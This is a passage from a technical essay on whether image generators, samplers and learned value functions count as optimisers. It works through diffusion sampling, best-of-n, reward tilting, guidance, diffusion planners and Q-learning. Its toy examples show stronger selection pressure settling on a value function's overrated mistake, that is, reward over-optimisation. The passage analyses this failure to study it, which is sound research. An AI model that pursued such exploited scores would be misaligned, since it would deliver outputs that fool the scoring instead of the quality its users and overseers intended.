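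The all-zero face is also weak evidence of which face is most probable, because its input was unlike any in StyleGAN's training. StyleGAN rescales each list of latents to a standard length before using it, and a list of zeros is the only one it cannot rescale. The network still produced a normal face, which is reassuring about how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

Krueger's version requires calculating pixel densities. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (Krusinga, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes methods for extracting such densities from GANs. For diffusion models, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the highest-density pictures. Their sampler runs normally until the noise falls to a chosen level, then switches to the reverse-time equation with the full push and no noise. This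 finds the exact mode only for Gaussian data, but reliably finds pictures with far higher densities than ordinary samples. In one test on a model of small photographs, they compared the sampler's outputs at each of several noise levels with 512 ordinary samples, and no ordinary sample had a higher density.

If the sampler switched early, while there was still a lot of noise, it tended to produce blank images. Switching at moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons, and switching late gave blurry photographs. Karczewski and colleagues then blurred real photographs of faces and found that this always raised their density, with more blur raising it further. Density also had a 97% correlation with how far a picture could be compressed, because a picture with less detail has both a smaller file and a higher density.

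So Krueger's objection matters in practice, because the mode over latents can be an ordinary face even when images near the mode over pixels are blank or blurred. The blank and blurred faces came from diffusion models rather than StyleGAN, but those models learned from similar photographs.

Researchers disagree about exactly which pictures have the highest density. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) ranked images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found single objects on plain backgrounds at the top and dense textures at the bottom. This fits a link between simplicity and probability that Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) had described in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. But *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) reports that its model gave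 sharper ImageNet pictures higher densities than blurrier ones. That ranking compared different photographs, whereas Karczewski and colleagues tested the effect of blur more directly by blurring the same photograph by different amounts. The disagreement still shows that the most probable picture can depend on the model.

High probability density is a poor guide to quality. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* found that when a model fills in a missing square in the middle of a photograph, the most probable filling is not necessarily the best-looking or most accurate one.

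Gao similarly remarked that the most probable essay is a single word or, if we correct for length, the same word repeated. Each further token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1, so a longer text can never be more probable than its own beginning. Correcting for length removes the advantage of shorter texts but favours repetition, because a word that has already appeared fifty times in a row is very likely to appear again. Gao's main point was that someone who wants a good essay should care about which essay scores highest for quality, not which is most probable. On how generators work, Gao agreed with Cannell that they do not maximise how face-like a picture is.

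### From random pixels to plausible pictures

Even if sampling does not maximise density, it might optimise something else. In the same discussion, cfoster0 asked whether steering random noise into the narrow region of plausible images is a straightforward example of optimisation pressure.

A photograph generator has far more optimisation power than the toy generator of ten-bit faces. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, usually stored in 8 bits each, or about 98,000 bits in total. TarFlow, one of the models listed in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, can describe ImageNet photographs of this size in about 3 bits per number, or 37,000 bits. Plausible photographs are therefore at most about 2³⁷⁰⁰⁰ of the 2⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures. A generator that reliably produces them has an optimisation power of about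 61,000 bits, compared with 8 bits for the toy generator.

The preference ordering behind this number has only two ranks, plausible and implausible, so a dull passport photograph ranks the same as the most face-like face imaginable. As with the toy generator, the number of bits is zero if the default is the generator's own distribution.

Flint's definition also seems to count a diffusion sampler as an optimiser. It requires a system to head for a small target set and to recover from disturbances on the way. For the sampler, the target set consists of plausible pictures, and the basin of attraction includes any canvas of random noise. In the one-pixel world, suppose σ has fallen to 0.5 and the canvas is at 0.5, heading for +1. If someone changes the canvas to −0.7, the best estimate of the clean value becomes −0.99, so the sampler heads for −1 instead and still ends up at a picture, though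 a different one.

Near its last step, a sampler is set to remove only a little noise, so it may leave a large scribble in place, and it cannot correct changes made after that step. A GAN generator does not count as an optimiser, because a single pass has no tendency to correct its own errors.

Whether a diffusion sampler counts as an optimiser also depends on how it produces the picture. Dieleman (2026), in *Learning the integral of a diffusion model*, describes ordinary sampling as movement along a path, with the network supplying the direction at each step. A flow map is a network that learns to jump along such a path directly. A perfect flow map that jumps from noise to picture in one step gives the same picture from the same noise as the deterministic sampler, but it has no intermediate picture to disturb. By Flint's definition, the step-by-step sampler is an optimising system and the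 one-step flow map is not, even though their outputs match. A search program and a table of its stored answers can differ in the same way.

### Descent on distance

Permenter and Yuan (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, make the optimisation more exact. They consider the set K of clean pictures and the function

f(x) = ½ (distance from x to K)²

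Gradient descent on f moves x straight towards the nearest clean picture. They show that DDIM, a widely used deterministic sampler, does approximately this. If the denoiser always pointed exactly at the nearest clean picture, each step would be

xₜ₋₁ = xₜ − βₜ (xₜ − nearest clean picture), with βₜ = 1 − σₜ₋₁/σₜ

For instance, if each noise level is 0.85 times the one before, every step covers 15% of the remaining distance, and about 20% of the original distance is left after ten steps.

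Permenter and Yuan explain why removing noise resembles moving to the nearest clean picture by assuming that clean pictures form a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. Almost all of the random noise then points away from the surface, so when there is little noise, the nearest clean picture is close to the original. When there is a lot, the canvas is so far from the surface that any average of clean pictures lies in roughly the right direction. The noise at the start typically puts the canvas 50 to 100 times as far from the clean pictures as the two most distant training pictures are from each other.

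A real denoiser makes errors, so their main theorem assumes only that each error is at most a fixed fraction of the distance to K whenever the noise level is a fair estimate of that distance. The theorem shows that if the noise level matches the distance at the start and the sampler lowers it slowly enough, it remains a fair estimate at every step. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they estimated that an ideal denoiser's error was at most 10% and that the noise level was right to within a factor of two. The theorem does not cover large disturbances, because pushing the canvas much further from K makes the noise level misleading. Even with very many steps, the theorem does not guarantee that the distance falls to zero.

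This reading is more than a relabelling, since Permenter and Yuan used it to design a better sampler. The direction to the nearest clean picture should not change along a straight path towards it, so they combined the denoiser's current and previous outputs to reduce errors. They compared samplers on a text-to-image model, allowing each to run the network only ten times. Theirs had an FID of 13.77, against 14.06 for DDIM and between 15.43 and 19.43 for three others. (FID measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, and lower is better.)

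The objective f is zero for every clean picture, so once the canvas reaches the surface, no face on it is better than any other. Which face comes out depends on the starting noise. Descent on distance is therefore an incomplete account of sampling. A machine that turned all noise into the same photograph would also bring the distance to zero, but it would be useless as a generator.

### Descent in the space of distributions

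To explain how often each picture appears, we have to consider the distribution of possible canvases instead of a single canvas. If we run the Langevin update on a million canvases at once, their distribution ρ gradually approaches p. Richard Jordan, David Kinderlehrer and Felix Otto proved in 1998 that, in the limit of small steps, this movement is steepest descent on the KL divergence from ρ to p, a standard measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

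Steepest descent requires a way to measure the length of a step. They used the Wasserstein distance W, which treats probability like a heap of sand and measures how far we have to move the sand to turn one heap into another. For a short time h, the next distribution is approximately the ρ that minimises

KL(ρ‖p) + W(ρ, current distribution)² / 2h

The first term rewards getting closer to p, and the second penalises moving too much sand too far. The KL divergence itself has two parts:

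KL(ρ‖p) = E[−log p(x)] − H(ρ)

The average is over canvases drawn from ρ, and H(ρ) is the entropy of ρ, a measure of how spread out it is. Moving every canvas towards the mode would make the first part as small as possible, but it would also reduce the entropy, and lower entropy makes the total larger. The gradient term in the Langevin update lowers the first part, and the noise term raises the entropy. The total is zero, its lowest value, only when ρ and p are the same.

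The toy generator draws its four faces equally often. A machine that always produced the first face would have a KL divergence of 2 bits from this distribution, even though every picture it made would be a perfect face. For a continuous distribution p, such as the Gaussian over latents, a machine that always returns the mode has infinite KL divergence from p. A system that minimises KL divergence therefore cannot produce the same face every time.

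Sampling is optimisation in this sense, but it improves the distribution rather than a single canvas. A single canvas has no KL divergence to lower, and a program that updates one canvas does not calculate ρ or its entropy. The same mathematics describes a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water, with an even spread as the target p, so these grounds for calling Langevin sampling an optimiser apply equally to the ink.

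### The verdict under each definition

| Definition | GAN generator | Diffusion sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Bits, compared with random pixels | Many | Many |
| Bits, compared with the generator's own distribution | None | None |
| Recovery from disturbance | No | Yes, within limits |
| Internal search | No | No, on the strict reading |
| Control | No | Only of its own canvas |
| Cross and colleagues' function | Zero power | Zero power |

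Yudkowsky thought a large number of bits was not enough to make something an optimiser, and that calling it one should also improve our predictions. Someone using a face generator gains no predictions this way. If they know it draws from the distribution of faces, they can already predict that a face will come out and roughly how often it will have glasses. The label may be more useful to someone designing samplers, because Permenter and Yuan got a better sampler by thinking of the process as descent.

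Internal search is the hardest criterion to judge. Hubinger and colleagues require a system to search through candidates for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A diffusion sampler improves a candidate step by step, as gradient descent does, but it never scores the candidate. The program uses only estimated directions and contains neither the distance to K nor the density. Someone who counts an estimated gradient as a representation of the objective could still say that the sampler meets the criterion, with closeness to any clean picture as its objective. The table covers only the sampling procedure. A network could still contain a search within a single pass, as TreeQN does by design.

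In Demski's terms, the sampler performs no selection, because it works on one sample and never tries another. It is more like the heat-seeking missile, but it steers a list of numbers in its own memory and has no sensors to detect anything outside.

In the definition by Cross and colleagues, plain sampling has zero power (k = 0) and leaves the starting distribution p unchanged. To maximise density instead, we would set the target g to log p and raise k, so that their Boltzmann optimiser turns p into a distribution proportional to p¹⁺ᵏ. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, k = 1 raises the probability of heads to 69%, and as k grows without limit, 100 tosses almost always give 100 heads. For a generator of photographs, the same change would shift the output from ordinary faces towards the images with the highest density, which seem to be blurred or blank in the models that Karczewski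 and colleagues studied.

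## How sampling procedures add optimisation pressure

Developers usually modify plain sampling to favour the outputs they want, such as correct answers, pictures that match a prompt or robot movements that succeed. They can do this without changing the network's weights. Modifying the procedure in this way increases the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly the procedure selects for outputs with a high score.

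### Temperature and beam search

The simplest changes to sampling use only the generator's own probabilities. At temperature T, a program raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first word's probability rises to 0.66 at T = 0.5 and to 0.994 at T = 0.1.

Always taking the most probable next word can miss the most probable text. Suppose a two-word text starts with A (probability 0.6) or B (0.4). Ten different words can follow A, each with probability 0.1, while one word follows B 90% of the time. A program that takes the most probable word each time starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.06. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each by every possible word, and keeps the most probable results. If it keeps two, it finds the text that starts with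 B, which has probability 0.36.

Beam search compares candidates by an explicit objective, so it is an optimiser by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, even if the network inside it is not. That objective is probability, so a wide enough beam will tend towards the most probable output, which for essays is a single word or endless repetition. A procedure that selects for quality needs a score other than the model's probability.

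### Best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, a program draws n outputs from a generator, scores each with a value function and returns the highest-scoring one. This does not change the generator.

There is a simple formula for how much selection this can apply. Rank each output by the fraction u of the generator's outputs that score lower. If there are very many possible outputs and no ties, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 for a single draw. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is

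log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a result in nats when it uses natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The result is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Once n is large, adding one more nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws.

Many papers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n becomes nearly certain to return the higher-scoring output, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long texts.

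The divergence limits how much the score can improve. If the generator's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, no procedure that stays within K nats of the base distribution can raise the average score by more than √(2K). The limit is 1.9 for best-of-16 and 3.4 for best-of-1,000, and the actual gains are 1.8 and 3.2. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends this kind of bound to other distributions. Best-of-n can only return something the generator has produced, so its gain depends on how often the base distribution produces very high scores.

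### A leak in the toy generator

The toy generator of ten-bit pictures produces only faces, but trained generators rarely exclude all unwanted outputs. A language model, for example, normally gives every possible token a nonzero probability.

Suppose, then, that the toy generator leaks 1% of its probability evenly over the 1,020 non-faces. The value function gives each face a score of 1 and most non-faces 0, but it wrongly gives one non-face a score of 2. The generator produces this overrated string once in 102,000 draws. Best-of-n returns it whenever it turns up among the n drafts, which has probability

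1 − (1 − 1/102,000)ⁿ

| n | A face | The overrated string | Any other non-face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.997% | 0.003% | 0.0001% |
| 16 | 99.98% | 0.016% | Almost never |
| 1,000 | 99.02% | 0.98% | Almost never |
| 100,000 | 38% | 62% | Almost never |

A little selection makes the system more reliable, because the value function correctly rejects nearly all of the generator's mistakes. In this example, three drafts is the best number and gets most of this benefit. More drafts mainly increase the chance of hitting the value function's own mistake. Best-of-1,000 returns a non-face about as often as plain sampling does, but almost always the same one.

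Best-of-16 also illustrates the gap that Beirami and colleagues found. It moves the output only about 0.01 nats from the base distribution, far below the limit of 1.8, because the four faces tie and the program does not favour any of them.

### Tilting by a reward

Instead of choosing n, a developer can state how much divergence from the base distribution p a higher score is worth. The aim is then to find the distribution π that maximises

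E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖p)

where r is the reward, meaning the score to be raised, and β is the price of each nat. In a survey, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, give this as the standard objective for fitting a generator to human preferences by reinforcement learning. It has an exact solution:

π(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

This is the Boltzmann optimiser of Cross and colleagues, with the reward as its target and 1/β as its power. Developers often approximate the solution by further training, which changes the weights, but they can also approximate it with a sampling procedure that leaves the weights fixed. In the toy world, exact tilting gives these results.

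| β | A face | The overrated string | Any other non-face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilting | 99% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.15% | 0.007% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 18% | Almost never |
| 0.05 | 0.02% | 99.98% | Almost never |

As with best-of-n, mild pressure helps and strong pressure does harm. The change is much more abrupt here, because β appears inside an exponential.

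A diffusion sampler has a practical difficulty with tilting. The reward applies to finished pictures, but the sampler has to decide which way to go while the canvas is still noisy. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial, solves this with a "soft" value function, which scores an unfinished canvas xₜ by the rewards of the pictures it might become:

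v(xₜ) = β log E[exp(r(x₀)/β) | xₜ]

Suppose a canvas has a 10% chance of becoming a picture with reward 1 and a 90% chance of becoming one with reward 0. Its average reward is 0.1. Its soft value is 0.16 under weak tilting (β = 1) and 0.77 under strong tilting (β = 0.1), and it approaches 1, the reward of the best outcome, as β approaches zero.

If a sampler multiplies the probability of each possible next canvas by exp(v/β) and rescales, its finished pictures follow the tilted distribution exactly. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes two approximations. The sampler can nudge the canvas along the gradient of v, or run many canvases in parallel and randomly keep or drop them according to their values. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) notes that the classical version of the second method is exact only with infinitely many canvases and a perfect value function.

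### Guidance

Text-to-image programs mostly steer by gradients. Let c be a prompt, such as "dog", and let p(c | x) be the probability that a classifier gives to that label for a noisy picture x. Bayes' rule implies that

∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x)

In classifier guidance, the sampler follows the right-hand side but multiplies the classifier's term by a weight w. Classifier-free guidance does without the classifier. The program runs the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two gradients:

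w ∇ log p(x | c) + (1 − w) ∇ log p(x)

The difference between the two gradients is the gradient of log p(c | x), so the generator acts as its own classifier. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and w = 1 is ordinary sampling for the prompt. Above 1, the sampler exaggerates the prompt's effect. According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), this makes pictures match the prompt better but often makes them less varied and their colours too strong. Nearly all text-to-image programs use values above 1 anyway, because pictures sampled at w = 1 tend to be incoherent and to match the prompt poorly, as Bradley and Nakkiran observe in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024).

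At any one noise level, the combined gradient is the log-density gradient of a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ. This is a reward tilt, with log p(c | x) as the reward and 1/w as β. Bradley and Nakkiran proved that the finished pictures do not generally follow the same formula. The guided sampler tilts the noised distribution at every step, which gives a different result from tilting the clean distribution and then adding noise, so its directions do not lead back to the clean tilted distribution.

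In one case that they worked out exactly, pictures are single numbers with mean 0, and their variance is 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. For w = 5, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.33. The sampler that adds fresh noise at each step produces a variance of 0.22, and the deterministic sampler produces 0.0625, which is what exact tilting would give at w = 31. The optimisation pressure can thus be much stronger than exact tilting would apply at the same w, and it depends on the sampler.

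Guidance can also move samples to the wrong place. In a second example from Bradley and Nakkiran, the data form two well-separated clusters and the prompt specifies one of them. Exact tilting leaves that cluster almost unchanged, but guidance shifts its centre. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) reports that in a similar example with w = 5, the samples bunched too tightly and some landed where the original data had very low probability.

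*Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (Metzer, Elad and colleagues, 2026) compares how much guidance raises the average log p(c | x) with how far it departs from ordinary sampling for the prompt, measured by KL divergence. The paper proves that, at any given noise level, the tilted distribution gives the largest possible rise for its divergence. At weight w, a small further rise adds w − 1 nats of divergence per unit. In Bradley and Nakkiran's one-number example, increasing the weight of an exact tilt from 1 to 3 raises the average log p(c | x) by 0.125 and adds 0.10 nats of divergence. Increasing it from 3 to 9 raises the average by only another 0.075 and adds another 0.31 nats. When Metzer and colleagues tested several image models, standard guidance fell short of the best possible trade-off, and some other guidance methods came closer.

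### Optimising the noise

A finished sample depends only on the weights and the random numbers that go in, so a program can also search for better random numbers. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, start with ordinary Gaussian noise z, generate a picture M(z) and calculate how its reward would change if each number in z changed slightly. They then adjust z by gradient ascent on

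r(M(z))

and repeat. This is direct optimisation, since a new search runs for every picture. In a small demonstration, they trained a diffusion model to produce points spread evenly over a ring and chose a reward with many separate peaks. Over 100 steps, the points left their even spread and gathered at the peaks.

Best-of-n can select an output only if the generator happens to produce it, whereas noise optimisation can search for it directly. In the toy world, a program that tried every setting of the leaky generator's noise would find the overrated string every time, even though only one random draw in 102,000 produces it. Tang and colleagues found the same problem with images, where some optimised pictures had high rewards but no longer belonged to the distribution the model had learned. They penalise noise vectors that would be very improbable as Gaussian noise, which partly restores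 the limit that random sampling places on optimisation.

### Tree search

*Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) builds a search tree around a diffusion model that generates plans. The program divides a long plan into a few segments. Each node of the tree is a partly denoised plan, and its branches are different ways of denoising the next segment, with guidance on or off.

Each round has four steps, which *Fast Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion* (2025) also describes. The program chooses a promising node, adds a branch to it, makes a rough version of the rest of the plan by skipping most of the denoising steps, and uses the result's reward to update the value of every node on the path. Later rounds can then concentrate on the better branches, whereas best-of-n generates each draft independently, so earlier drafts can't improve later ones. There is no comparably simple formula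 for how far tree search diverges from the base distribution, but its optimisation pressure can increase with every round.

### Planning by diffusion

When a program carries out the plans that a generative model produces, the model becomes part of a system that acts. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du et al., 2022) introduced this approach with a model called Diffuser, trained on recorded trajectories. Each trajectory lists the states that a robot or other system passed through and the actions it took. Diffuser generates all the steps of a plan together, as an image model does with pixels. A second network, J, estimates the total reward of a plan that is still noisy.

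The program observes the current state and fills a plan with noise. At each denoising step, it shifts the plan slightly in the direction that raises J and overwrites the plan's first state with the observed one. When the plan is finished, the program carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again, which is control in Demski's terms.

Janner and colleagues used one set of weights for three block-stacking tasks, scored on a scale where 0 was random performance and 100 was perfect. Plain sampling, which imitated the demonstrations in the training data, scored 58.7 at building towers. With added guidance, the same network scored 45.6 at stacking blocks in a given order and 58.9 at rearranging existing stacks.

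Conventional planners search over the predictions of a learned model, and a powerful search tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. Janner and colleagues hoped to avoid this with Diffuser, which makes planning almost the same as sampling. When they instead used Diffuser inside a conventional planner, only to predict outcomes, the planner performed no better than random, so the weights alone do not explain how well the system plans.

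Guidance can still produce infeasible plans. The soft value function is the correct guide for a tilted distribution, but J learns to predict the average return, which in the earlier example would be 0.1 instead of 0.16. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, proved that the resulting error in the gradient can grow with the square root of the number of values in the plan. Such errors can make plans infeasible, and some of the plans they examined went straight through the walls of a maze. Their correction finds recorded trajectories similar to the current plan and moves the plan back towards them after each guided step. It raised Diffuser's score in a large maze from 123.0 to 151.9. In mazes with a simulated walking robot, it raised the average score of a two-level planner from 55.3 to 86.7. Keeping plans realistic increased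 the return in these tests, so realism and high return do not always conflict.

Some planners use best-of-n instead of guidance, which means generating several plans without guidance and selecting the one that a value function scores highest. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models and found that this can work better than guidance. However, the value function estimates long-term reward and does not check that a plan is possible. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) warns that the selected plan may begin with a movement that the robot cannot make.

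### Return and realism under stronger guidance

Guidance can improve a planner's results, but stronger guidance does not always help. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used classifier-free guidance to choose intermediate goals for a robot. The planner outperformed earlier methods on a range of navigation and manipulation tasks, especially in mazes.

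The useful strength of guidance depends on the task. *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (2025) applied a similar method to policies that choose one action at a time. In simple tasks such as balancing a pole, performance kept improving even at large weights, but in simulated walking it dropped sharply once the weight passed a modest level. *DynaGuide* (2025) reports that earlier work found strong guidance makes robot movements jerky or incoherent. One exception is the planner in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025), whose performance hardly depended on the guidance weight in a test that involved picking up and placing objects. This may be because the planner also favours plans that agree with a learned model of how actions affect the world.

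Even the score that the guidance is meant to raise can stop improving. *Steepest Guidance* (2026) multiplied the guidance for an image model by increasingly large factors and found that this helped only to some extent, possibly because it also magnified errors in the guidance. In the toy world, the procedure fails differently, by finding a high score that is undeserved. Experiments on over-optimised reward models have also found this second kind of failure.

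### Conditioning or maximising

People describe these procedures as either conditioning or maximising. Conditioning means sampling from the outputs that happen to be good. Janner and colleagues derive their method this way, without referring to a maximum. They suppose that each plan has probability exp(J) of being labelled "optimal", with all rewards zero or negative, and then sample from the plans with that label. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026), a paper on automated bidding, uses the second description. It treats a guided diffusion planner as an optimiser of trajectories, and splits each step into a pull towards familiar data, a drift towards high returns, and random noise.

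Both readings are correct, and a procedure can move smoothly from one towards the other. One way to sample from a reward-tilted distribution is to draw from the generator and accept each draw with probability

exp((r − highest possible r)/β)

In the toy world at β = 1, the program always accepts the overrated string, accepts a face 37% of the time and accepts any other string 14% of the time. At β = 0.05 the program still only draws and filters, but it accepts just one face in 485 million, so it nearly always keeps drawing until it gets the overrated string, which has the highest score.

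The guidance weight works in the same way. For a whole number w, sampling from the distribution p(x) · p(c | x)ʷ is equivalent to drawing a picture from p(x), asking w independent judges whether it shows a dog, and keeping it only if they all say yes. Suppose one picture convinces 99% of judges and another, equally probable picture convinces 90%. The first is 1.1 times as likely to be kept with one judge, 2.6 times as likely with ten and about 14,000 times as likely with a hundred. When w is large enough, conditioning on the label "dog" therefore amounts to searching for the picture that judges are most likely to call a dog.

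Conditioning does not turn into maximising at any particular value of β or w, but an overrated output does become more likely than the good ones at a definite point. This happens when its advantage in score, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it is under the base distribution. In the toy world, the overrated string scores 1 higher than a face, and faces are together about 101,000 times as probable. The logarithm of 101,000 is 11.5, so the string becomes more likely than the faces when β falls below 1/11.5, or about 0.087. To calculate this threshold, a developer would have to know how badly the value function overrates its worst mistake and how often the generator produces it. One safety proposal, the quantiliser, limits the pressure in advance by drawing at random from a fixed top fraction of the base distribution.

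## What a learned value function does, and what happens when its score is maximised

A learned value function only scores its inputs, whereas the face generator produces pictures, so Cannell's claim that function B is not an optimiser looks even safer than the same claim about the face generator. But one common method trains the function to predict a number whose calculation includes a maximum, and people usually want the scores so that they can choose between options.

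### What the numbers mean

A utility function over world states, such as B, gives each complete description of how things turn out a number that represents a preference. Doubling every utility, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change any choice, including choices between gambles. The number doesn't depend on how likely the outcome is or how anyone could bring it about.

A reward model's scores come from people's comparisons. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is

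1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

A lead of one point therefore means that people would choose y 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. The formula uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt, so if a reward model gives 3 to an essay and 2 to a poem written for another prompt, that doesn't mean the essay is better. The scores also reflect what the raters chose, and raters sometimes overlook mistakes.

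The V and Q functions of reinforcement learning are forecasts of reward. Suppose a program writes the toy world's ten-bit pictures one bit at a time and receives a reward of 1 if the result is a face. If it chooses bits by tossing a coin, the value of the empty canvas is 4/1,024, or 1/256. The value rises to 1/128 after a 0, since all four faces start with 0, and falls to zero after a 1. If the program instead always completes a face when it can, the value of the empty canvas is 1.

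The two forecasts can also rank states differently. One of the 256 ways to continue from 00 gives a face, compared with three of the 256 from 01. The coin-tosser's value function therefore rates 01 three times as high as 00, while the perfect player's rates them equally.

*Q-SFT* (2024) gives the standard relations between V and Q. Under a given policy, V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take. Under the best policy, V is the highest Q among the available actions. For the coin-tosser's first bit, Q is 1/128 for a 0 and zero for a 1, and the average is 1/256 as before. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) uses the same kind of forecast for reasoning problems, basing a step's Q-value on the probability that the policy will go on to reach the correct answer.

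| Function | Input | What the score means | What a program needs to choose by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function | A whole outcome | How strongly someone prefers it | Candidate plans and predictions of their outcomes |
| Reward model | A prompt and a response | How well the response would do in raters' comparisons | Candidate responses |
| V | A state | Expected future reward under a policy | Possible actions and a prediction of where each leads |
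| Q | A state and an action | Expected future reward if the policy takes over after that action | A list of actions |

### Choosing by a score

None of these functions picks anything. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) accordingly defines best-of-n sampling separately from the reward model it uses. Three programs could use function B with the same weights, one to look for the best future, another to look for the worst, and a third to sound an alarm when the predicted score drops.

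The functions differ in how much work they leave to the program that chooses. A program choosing by B has to generate plans, predict the state of the world after each one, and compare the results. A program choosing by a Q-function only has to read one number for each action and take the highest, which is a single line of code. A Q-function's need for a chooser is therefore not much reassurance, because the chooser is so easy to add.

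### The maximum inside Q-learning

Q-learning is a common way to train a Q-function, and it is the hardest case for anyone who says that value functions have nothing to do with optimising. *DOM-Q-NET* (2019), a system that learns to operate web pages, uses a version of it. In the basic method, the program takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then computes a target for Q(s, a):

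y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the network's weights, and γ is the discount factor. Training changes the current weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. The target y is calculated as if the program will take the best action next, even if it took a different one when the data were recorded.

In the toy world, with γ = 1, the function learns in the first round of training which final bits complete a face. In the second round, the target for the ninth bit is the maximum of Q over the two possible final bits, so it is 1 if at least one of them would complete a face. Each further round carries this information back one more bit. After ten rounds, Q has the value 1 for a first bit of 0 and the value 0 for a first bit of 1. A program that always writes the bit with the higher Q, breaking ties in any way, will then produce a face every time. This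 holds even if the training data came entirely from coin tosses, as long as they covered all the strings.

The finished function stores what a search for continuations would have found, so it does not search when it is used. It is much like the table of good board-game moves that engineers filled in advance. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* classifies Q-learning as amortised optimisation for this reason. By the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, the Q-function alone is not an optimiser unless it plans internally, as TreeQN's does. But the Q-function and the line of code that picks the top action together meet the definition, because the combined system compares candidates by an explicit score.

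This search is only one step deep. Each choice in the toy world is between two bits, yet ten such choices reliably hit a target that random bits hit once in 256 tries. So how much a system searches when it runs can be a poor guide to how much optimisation went into its behaviour.

Taking the maximum also biases the estimate upward. Suppose two actions are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher estimate will be too high by 0.56 on average. Q-learning copies that excess into the target for the previous state, where taking another maximum can add to it.

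### AlphaGo with and without search

The Go program AlphaGo combined learned functions with tree search. Its policy network suggested moves, its value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and the search explored sequences of moves. Conjecture's essay uses AlphaGo as an example of a hybrid, in which the value network lets the search assess positions without playing every line to the end.

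In 2016 DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, published Elo ratings for several versions of the program. A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to expected odds of ten to one. The full program on a single machine was rated 2,890. Without the value network, the search had to rely on fast simulated games to judge positions, and the rating was 2,416. The policy network playing without search was rated 1,517, which implies odds of about 2,700 to one in favour of the full program.

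AlphaGo Zero, a successor that DeepMind described in 2017, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Search still added more than 2,000 points, but the network alone had a higher rating than the full single-machine program of the year before. It was trained to predict the moves that its own searches favoured, so it kept much of the benefit of search when search was switched off.

### Turning scores into distributions and back

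In the 2022 discussion, Gao said that distributions over states and utility functions over states are fundamentally different objects. As a statement about mathematics this is too strong, because we can convert either into the other. Any score on a finite set of outcomes defines a distribution at any temperature T:

p(x) = exp(score(x)/T) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(score/T) over all outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Conversely, any distribution p defines a score, T log p(x), which is minus infinity for impossible outcomes.

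Models defined by such a score are called energy-based models, where the energy is the score with its sign reversed. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe generators, classifiers and planners in these terms. They distinguish the energy, the procedure that samples from it or optimises it, and the method of fitting it to data. On this view, a system samples or maximises depending on the procedure chosen, and the same function can be used for both.

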